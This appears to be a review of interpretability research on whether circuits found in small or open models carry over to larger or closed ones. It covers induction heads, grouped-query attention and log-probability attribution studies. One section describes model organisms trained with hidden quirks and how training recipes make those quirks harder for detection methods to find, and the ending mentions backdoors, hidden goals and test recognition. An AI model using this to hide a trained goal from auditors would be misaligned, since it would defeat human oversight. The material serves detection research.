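The researchers calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward block directly raised the score of the correct letter. Of the model's 5,200 heads and blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Replacing the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer made the model give that answer most of the time. The methods therefore scaled well enough to find the last part of the circuit.

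Explaining what the components represent was harder. Some heads attended to the correct letter and copied it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions were enough to describe where these heads attended, and guessed that the dimensions encoded "Nth item in a list". The guess was only partly right. If it were fully right, changing the labels wouldn't matter, but when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, the three-dimensional description recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads hardly seemed to contribute, and the model did badly.

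### Induction heads in larger models

Research on induction heads shows that a finding can change with model size, though size may not be the only reason. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads may provide most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier parts of a prompt. The evidence was strong for small models made only of attention layers but, as the paper acknowledged, mainly correlational for large models.

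Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt have in common, such as giving a word's opposite. They tested 12 models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters in four steps:

1. They repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. This gave its induction score.
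2. They took each head's average output on correct examples of a task and inserted it into a run where the examples had shuffled answers. The rise in the probability of the right answer gave the head's function vector score.
3. They disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type by replacing their outputs with an average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Each prompt contained ten worked examples.
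4. They repeated this but spared the top 2% of heads of the other type.

The last step was necessary because heads that score highly on one measure tend to score highly on the other. Without it, disabling induction heads did more damage than disabling random heads, which seemed to confirm the older claim. When the step was included, disabling induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little damage as disabling random heads, while disabling function vector heads still did serious damage. In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally.

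The conclusion therefore depends on model size, but Yin and Steinhardt consider the way in-context learning was measured more important. The 2022 paper measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent reversal arose because researchers used "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

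During training, some induction heads became function vector heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Induction heads recur across model sizes, but what they contribute depends on the model's size, the stage of training and the ability researchers measure. The newest and largest model tested was Llama 2 7B, so it's unclear whether these results hold for frontier models.

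### Differences between families

An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it copies information from, and its values determine what it copies. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Qwen2.5 models, which use this design, with Pythia models, in which every head has its own keys and values. He disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task.

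| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Repeating a random pattern | No circuit found, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that all sizes in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. Most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so he suggests that these models may be easier to analyse than people assume.

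The comparison can't establish this because the two families also differ in training data, tokenisation and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. He also gave them different prompts for the factual task. The counts aren't quite comparable either. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of values, so removing one set disrupts all six. Six removals could therefore affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 needed in Pythia 1.4B on the same task.

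That can't explain the 50-to-1 difference on facts. But in the two larger Qwen models the critical head is in the first layer, where damage may spoil the input to every later layer, so losing the answer doesn't show that the head retrieves the fact. Venkatesh also describes a sharp change in factual recall between the two smallest Qwen models, but he reports eight removals for the smallest model in his text and one in his results table. A fairer test would train two models that differ only in attention design.

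Some mechanisms recur across model families. The letter-counting study by Datta and colleagues found the same late suppression of correct answers in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Their mistakes differed, with Qwen and Gemma usually answering "1" and Llama's answers spread almost evenly.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which Trott cites, predicts that larger models trained on more data represent information in increasingly similar ways. If this is right, a large open model could be more informative about the most capable models than several small ones. In Trott's own experiment, attention heads developed more similarly across larger models, as the hypothesis would suggest, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters. Similar representations wouldn't guarantee similar circuits, since two models could use the same information differently. Yin and Steinhardt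 see the changing role of induction heads as evidence against strong versions of universality, the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms.

### Predicting interpretability from smaller models

If interpretability changed predictably with scale, researchers could measure it in small models and extrapolate to larger ones. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs tested whether it does, using Steerling-8B, a model it designed to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a module between the model's last layer and its output. The module expresses the model's state as a sum of named concepts, concepts the model learns on its own, and a remainder.

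They trained smaller models across a thousandfold range of computing power, *C*, and fitted a curve to each measure *m*:

*m*(*C*) = *e* ± *A C*^(−*β*)

Here *e* is the value that the measure approaches as computing power grows without limit, and *A* and *β* determine how fast it approaches that value. A second fit treated the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. The table compares both predictions with the finished 8B model.

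| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the output that comes from concepts (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's label and the words it promotes, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

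All four measures improved with scale in the smaller models, and most predictions were close. For the overlap measure, however, the second fit explained more of the variation among the smaller models (94% compared with 75%), but its prediction for the 8B model was further off.

Training directly encourages the first three properties, so their improvement is not very surprising. The fourth isn't a training target, and it was slightly below both predictions. Madsen and colleagues also developed the model they evaluated. Their results suggest that developers can build in certain interpretable properties that persist as a model is scaled up to 8 billion parameters, but don't show whether an ordinary model becomes easier or harder to understand as it grows.

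### How the training of test models affects the results

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to behave in a particular way. A method seems to work if it finds that behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that success depends heavily on how the model was trained to show the behaviour.

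Researchers gave models of about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained the models on example conversations, documents that convey the quirk, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data, for a total of six recipes. In a seventh, they added the quirk to one stage of OLMo's original post-training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire a behaviour.

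Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirk with several methods, including the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Detection varied widely even between models that behaved alike. The more realistic training recipe usually produced some of the models in which activation oracles had the most trouble detecting the quirk. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so random variation probably doesn't explain the pattern.

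Indirect training made the quirks even harder to detect. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in student models trained on their answers. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teacher had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

No simple rule predicted which models' quirks would be hard to detect. Earlier work had found that adding unrelated training data made detection harder. In eight comparisons with activation oracles in this study, adding such data lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training recipes also differed between OLMo and Gemma.

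The best results generally required comparing the model with a version from before the quirk was trained in. Investigators of a frontier model often have no such version, because an unwanted behaviour may have developed gradually alongside everything else the model learned. The study also supports Neel Nanda's warning, made about Anthropic's Jacobian lens test, that deliberately training a hidden goal into a model can make the goal unusually easy to find. But the study used small models and harmless quirks, and left out reinforcement learning, so it can't show how often the methods would miss deception in a frontier model.

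Narrow training can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the quirk. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two of the cake-baking models, both of which showed the quirk in 71% of relevant answers. One responded normally to ordinary questions, while the other kept repeating itself. A method that works on the damaged model may not work on an undamaged one.

### General principles and behaviour without a small counterpart

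Defenders of research on small models argue that it reveals general principles. The Pythia and letter-counting studies support this, but only for simple operations useful to nearly every language model, such as tracking names or looking back one token. The strongest support would come from finding the same mechanism in model families trained on different data, but there is less evidence of that.

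Sceptics reply that the behaviour people worry about in frontier models may have no counterpart in small ones. One possible example is Chinchilla's ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which its 7B version lacked. Lieberum and colleagues thought the likely reason was that such questions were rare in the training data, not that the task needs a large model. Mistral 7B, a later model of the same size, scores about 60% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by its developer's figures. A behaviour that only large models show in one generation can therefore appear in small models in the next, though they may produce it in a different way.

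Transfer is harder to establish for deception and long-term planning. Venkatesh leaves open whether his results hold for circuits behind deception, and Szablewski and colleagues think their 1B models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviour. None of these transfer studies compares mechanisms between models with and without mixture-of-experts architectures, long reasoning or image input, so they provide no evidence either way on whether findings carry over across those differences.

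Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning may be the easiest of the missing comparisons to make. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, starting from the same base model as V3, and published the weights of all three models. Researchers with enough GPUs could locate a circuit in the base model and check whether R1 still uses it.

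## Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one

Researchers can check whether a circuit found in one open model recurs in another. They can't look inside a closed model, so they study an open one in its place (a surrogate) and can only assume that the two work in much the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested that assumption. The only data it used from the closed models were the probabilities of their answers.

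### What log-probabilities reveal about the last layer

After its last layer, a language model has a vector *z* for the position where the next token will go. It also has a fixed vector *u*_k for every token *k* in its vocabulary. The token's score is the dot product *z*·*u*_k, and the model converts the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*k*) = exp(*z*·*u*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*·*u*_j)

Taking the logarithm for a particular token *t* gives

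log *P*(*t*) = *z*·*u*_t − log Σ_j exp(*z*·*u*_j)

The second term adds up the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every token. Subtracting the log-probability of another token *s* therefore cancels it:

log *P*(*t*) − log *P*(*s*) = *z*·(*u*_t − *u*_s)

If *t* is "true" and *s* is "false", the left side is the log-odds of the answer, *ℓ*. The right side is the projection of the model's last representation onto one direction, *v* = *u*_t − *u*_s. An API that returns both log-probabilities thus reveals one number about a hidden vector, though neither *z* nor *v* itself. (Models also write "True" or "TRUE", so the team added up nine spellings of each answer. The equation then holds only approximately, but the values barely change.)

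One number says little about a vector with thousands of entries. It becomes more useful when a researcher removes a piece of the prompt, runs the model again and records the change:

*a*_i = *ℓ*(full prompt) − *ℓ*(prompt without piece *i*)

Since *v* is the same for every prompt, the attribution of piece *i* equals Δ*z*·*v*, where Δ*z* is the change in the representation *z*. It is large only if *z* moves a long way and along *v*. Someone with the weights can measure the distance and the direction separately, while an API user sees only their combined effect.

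### Same answer, different sentence

Suppose two models read an invented passage about a lighthouse and answer "Is the lighthouse still in use?" Both answer "true" with log-odds of 4, which makes "true" about 55 times as probable as "false".

| Sentence removed | Attribution, open model | Attribution, closed model |
|---|---|---|
| "The lamp guides ships into the harbour every night." | 3.5 | 0.3 |
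| "The coastguard replaced the bulb last spring." | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| "The tower is made of granite." | 0 | 0 |

The open and closed models give the same answers with the same confidence. But a researcher who studied only the open model would wrongly conclude that an error in the first sentence could change the closed model's answer.

Chlenski and colleagues measure four kinds of agreement using *r*², the squared correlation between two sets of numbers. It runs from 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

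- Prediction fidelity compares two models' log-odds over many prompts.
- Attribution fidelity compares their attributions over many removed pieces. In the lighthouse example it is 0.11.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares an internal measurement, such as how much attention each piece receives. It requires the weights of both models.
- Cross-level fidelity tests whether an internal measurement in the surrogate predicts the attributions of the target. It requires only the surrogate's weights.

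Cross-level fidelity is closest to what interpretability researchers need, because it tests whether a finding about an open model's internals predicts how a closed model responds.

### Eleven models, four benchmarks

The team ran five models on its own hardware: Qwen2.5 in four sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. It used six others through APIs. Three of these, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, are closed. The other three are large Llama models with downloadable weights, but the team lacked the computing capacity to run them and counted them as closed. So only half of the 30 "open-to-closed" pairs have a target with closed weights.

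All four benchmarks have a fixed set of answers. BoolQ consists of true-or-false questions about a passage, ANLI of questions about whether one statement follows from another, WinoGrande of blanks to fill with one of two words, and RACE of multiple-choice reading questions. On BoolQ, the team used 3,270 prompts and removed 27,516 pieces one at a time, including instruction sentences and the question itself.

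For open-to-closed pairs on BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.669 and median attribution fidelity was 0.404. Removing single words instead of sentences lowered attribution fidelity to 0.130. Across all benchmarks and model pairs, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons.

Noise can't explain why attribution fidelity was so far below 1. The team ran every model five more times, and even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two least repeatable, gave consistent enough results to allow a score of 0.913 for that pair. The repeats also showed that hosted models may change between experiments. Gemini gave identical outputs in all five repeats, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected two months earlier, presumably because Google had changed something in between.

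Some of the agreement also has nothing to do with what the passage says. Removing the question, for example, pushes almost any model away from its answer. When the team shuffled attributions among pieces with the same role and position, in prompts where each model gave the same answer, 0.175 of the agreement remained. For passage sentences alone, the shuffled figure was 0.017, and the unshuffled figure for open-to-closed pairs was 0.365. The 0.365 figure is the best single estimate of how far a small open model and a hosted one respond to the same evidence.

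### How shared answers inflate prediction fidelity

Comparing 0.669 with 0.404 suggests that models often agree on an answer for different reasons. But the two numbers measure agreement in different ways. Suppose that half the questions have the answer "true", that both models' log-odds average +*m* on those and −*m* on the rest, and that the values within each half scatter independently with standard deviation *s*. Then

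*r* = *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

When *m* = 2*s*, *r* is 0.8 and *r*² is 0.64. The models would appear to agree well, even though one model's confidence on a "true" question does not help predict the other's.

So the team recalculated both measures within each class of correct answer. For Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity fell from 0.66 to 0.42 in one class and 0.35 in the other. The medians for all open-to-closed pairs moved in the same way:

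| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.429 | 0.388 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.333 | 0.320 |
| "True", both models right | 0.188 | 0.533 |
| "False", both models right | 0.150 | 0.489 |

The gap nearly disappears within a class, and it reverses when both models answer correctly. The last two rows need some care, because keeping only correct answers removes much of the variation in log-odds, which by itself lowers the correlation. Chlenski and colleagues present these rows as a diagnostic.

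An earlier abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICML, called agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over mechanistic findings from one model to another. The November 2026 version drops that phrase and includes the reversal. It makes the more modest but better supported claim that a high prediction score mostly shows that two models choose the same answers. The score is still a good way to choose between surrogates, because pairs of models with higher prediction fidelity nearly always had higher attribution fidelity too (rank correlation of 0.94 across 55 pairs).

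### Similar attention, different effects

Attention was far more similar across models than attributions were. The median *r*² between open models was 0.904 for the average attention to each piece of a BoolQ prompt. But one model's attention was almost useless for predicting another model's attributions, with an *r*² of 0.002.

Part of that failure arises because attention is never negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative depending on which answer the text supports. When the team ignored the sign and compared attention with only the size of the attributions, it explained about 20% of the variation, or 14% among passage sentences. How far *z* moved in the surrogate did better, explaining 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions on passage sentences.

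Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an access–validity inversion, because signals that require the weights were worse at predicting which text mattered than a test anyone can run through an API. The comparison favours the API test, though, since the thing being predicted was the effect of removing text. Attention was also a weak candidate, because researchers had disputed its value as an explanation for years. The team didn't try activation patching, sparse autoencoder features or circuits. Their result is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism from similar attention patterns, but it doesn't show whether patching results would carry over.

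Removing a sentence may leave a passage unlike anything the model saw in training, and the model's reaction may be peculiar to such passages. The team therefore also rewrote the instructions and measured how the log-odds shifted. On the hardest part of ANLI, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84 under the rewritten instructions, but their log-odds shifts agreed at only 0.095. Judged by the agreement between shifts, even a closed model from the same company would have been a poor surrogate.

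### Where a small model picks the right sentence

A median over thousands of prompts can hide a subset on which the surrogate works well. The team ranked BoolQ prompts by how strongly a single passage sentence supported Qwen2.5-14B's answer. This ranking requires nothing from the closed model. In the top third, Qwen and GPT-4o had the same most influential sentence on 82% of prompts, compared with 47% in the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question gives 63%. The pattern held for all six hosted models, and also with Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate.

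Qwen's confidence didn't help find these prompts, because a model can be very sure of an answer that doesn't depend on any one sentence. This happens especially with "false" answers, which often rest on something the passage leaves out rather than on a sentence that could be removed. The surrogate answered "true" to more than four fifths of the prompts in the top third.

The results on errors matter most for safety. When a hosted model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the same one, the two models had the same top sentence on 66–80% of prompts in the top third. When the hosted model was wrong and Qwen was right, the figure fell to 40–49%, no better than on the other prompts. People often want to explain a closed model because it did something unexpected, and a surrogate that behaves properly in the same situation is of little help.

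### A more favourable test

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They wanted to explain expensive models at a lower cost. LIME, one of the two methods they used, makes about a thousand altered copies of an input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula that gives each part of the text a weight. Explaining 50 examples this way takes 50,000 requests, which cost more than $100 with GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues instead ran the altered copies through small Qwen and Llama models, then checked how well the resulting formula predicted the expensive model's answers.

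For GPT-4o, explanations made from Qwen2.5 7B and 14B were more than 90% as accurate as those made from GPT-4o itself. Before a researcher uses a stand-in, a statistical test on up to 50 examples must show that its explanations are at least 90% as good as those from the model it replaces. The two models must then give the same answer on each new input, or the researcher must use the more expensive model for that input.

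This is compatible with Meta's much lower numbers. The screening keeps the cases where surrogates do best, and its threshold is the same 90% as the headline result. The measure is also more lenient than an *r*² between attributions, which falls when a surrogate gets the relative sizes of the effects wrong. A formula scores well if it predicts the target's answer on most altered copies, which is easy when few alterations change the answer.

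The practical tests are more convincing, because they changed GPT-4o's real prompts. One test deleted as many worked examples from a prompt as possible while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random deletion removed 46% of the examples, deletion guided by a Qwen model 55%, and deletion guided by GPT-4o's own explanations 60%. Liu and colleagues report the Qwen result as 91.7% of the GPT-4o result, but Qwen's improvement over random deletion was only about two thirds of GPT-4o's. That is still well worth having at a fraction of the cost, though it is weaker evidence than the 91.7% figure suggests that the two models share the same reasons for their answers.

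They expect small surrogates to do worse on problems that need hard reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic.

### Mechanisms and distilled copies

Neither study checks a mechanism inside a closed model, since only the developer could do that. Outsiders can at best look in an open model for something a developer has reported about its closed one. Neel Nanda and his colleagues got mixed results when they tried to repeat Anthropic's Jacobian lens experiments on Qwen. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports a clearer failure. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic had found that Claude models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had inserted into their activations. Llama 3.1 405B never did so in 400 trials, at any of four layers. The post tentatively attributes the difference to Anthropic's post-training, perhaps combined with scale. A single attempt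 on a model from 2024 can't settle the cause, but it shows that a large open model may lack a behaviour altogether, leaving no mechanism to study.

Methods that transfer findings between open models don't make an open model a substitute for a closed one. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) describes a way to translate a direction in one model's activations into a direction in another's, but fitting the translation requires activations from both models. Anyone who has the second model's activations could find the direction in them directly.

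Training the surrogate on the closed model's answers, known as distillation, would almost by definition raise prediction fidelity, so the two models would agree on more inputs. Liu and colleagues suggest light fine-tuning of this kind but leave it to future work, and the Meta team used its surrogates without further training. However, Szablewski and colleagues found trained quirks much harder to detect in student models that had learned them from another model's answers, so failing to find a quirk in a distilled copy is weak evidence that the original lacks it. A distilled surrogate's attributions would still need checking against the closed model.

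### APIs that no longer return log-probabilities

These checks depend on log-probabilities, which developers of closed models have been withdrawing. Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude and the GPT-5 family because neither exposes them, so the newest closed models in their study date from 2025. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), they were never available for Claude, and Google provided them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

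OpenAI's support for log-probabilities is less clear. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models had lacked them since o1-preview. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users reported getting some from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token. The other models often produced a server error when asked for more than one, which is a problem because log-odds need the values for both answers. These are users' reports, and the service was changing as they tested it, but they suggest that a surrogate test on GPT-5.1 may be possible.

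Most of the remaining access to log-probabilities is for open-weight models, which researchers can study directly, without a surrogate. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent the same request to every endpoint on OpenRouter. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. A survey of providers in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's API and a hosted version of Kimi, both of which serve open-weight models.

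Even APIs that provide token probabilities return them only for the most likely tokens, usually 20 at most. If a model assigns nearly all the probability to "true", "false" may be missing from the list, and the log-odds can't be calculated. For pairs involving GPT-4.1, a median of only 75% of the removed pieces could be compared, and the missing ones were those where a hosted model was most confident.

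In principle, a researcher without log-probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. But at log-odds of 8, the less likely answer comes up about once in 3,000 attempts, so seeing it ten times takes about 30,000 requests for one version of one prompt. Log-odds are also harder to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. By the time it writes "true" or "false", its reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the log-odds at that point mostly reflect what the model has just written, not which sentence of the passage led it there.

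A few other researchers used log-probabilities to compare open and closed models while they could still get them. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), researchers used an audit of open models to select 120 cases where invalid information in the prompt had either a strong or a weak influence. They then measured how far removing that information shifted the yes-or-no log-odds of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They got no usable log-probabilities from the other closed models they tried.

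### Which claims a surrogate can support

To check a surrogate's attributions, a researcher has to remove text from the closed model's prompts and record how its output changes. That procedure already measures the closed model's attributions directly. For claims about which parts of a prompt matter, a surrogate therefore saves money but provides no information that researchers couldn't get from the closed model itself. A researcher can validate the surrogate on 50 examples and use it on 50,000, provided that the task and the closed model stay the same.

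A surrogate would be most valuable for claims about mechanisms, which no API can confirm. A circuit found in an open model can still suggest a hypothesis about a closed one. If Qwen and Llama miscount letters because late layers suppress the right answer, a researcher can work out which words should cause the most errors and try them on GPT or Claude. Matching errors would make a similar mechanism more likely, but they wouldn't show that the closed model suppresses anything in its last layers, because quite different computations can produce the same mistakes. If the errors don't match, the hypothesis is probably wrong for that model, which is a firmer conclusion than a match would support.

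Researchers can't rule out a problem in a closed model such as Claude by studying an open one such as Qwen, however thoroughly they examine it. A backdoor, a hidden goal or a tendency to recognise tests may come from one company's training data or reinforcement learning, and there would be no reason to expect it in an open model trained elsewhere.
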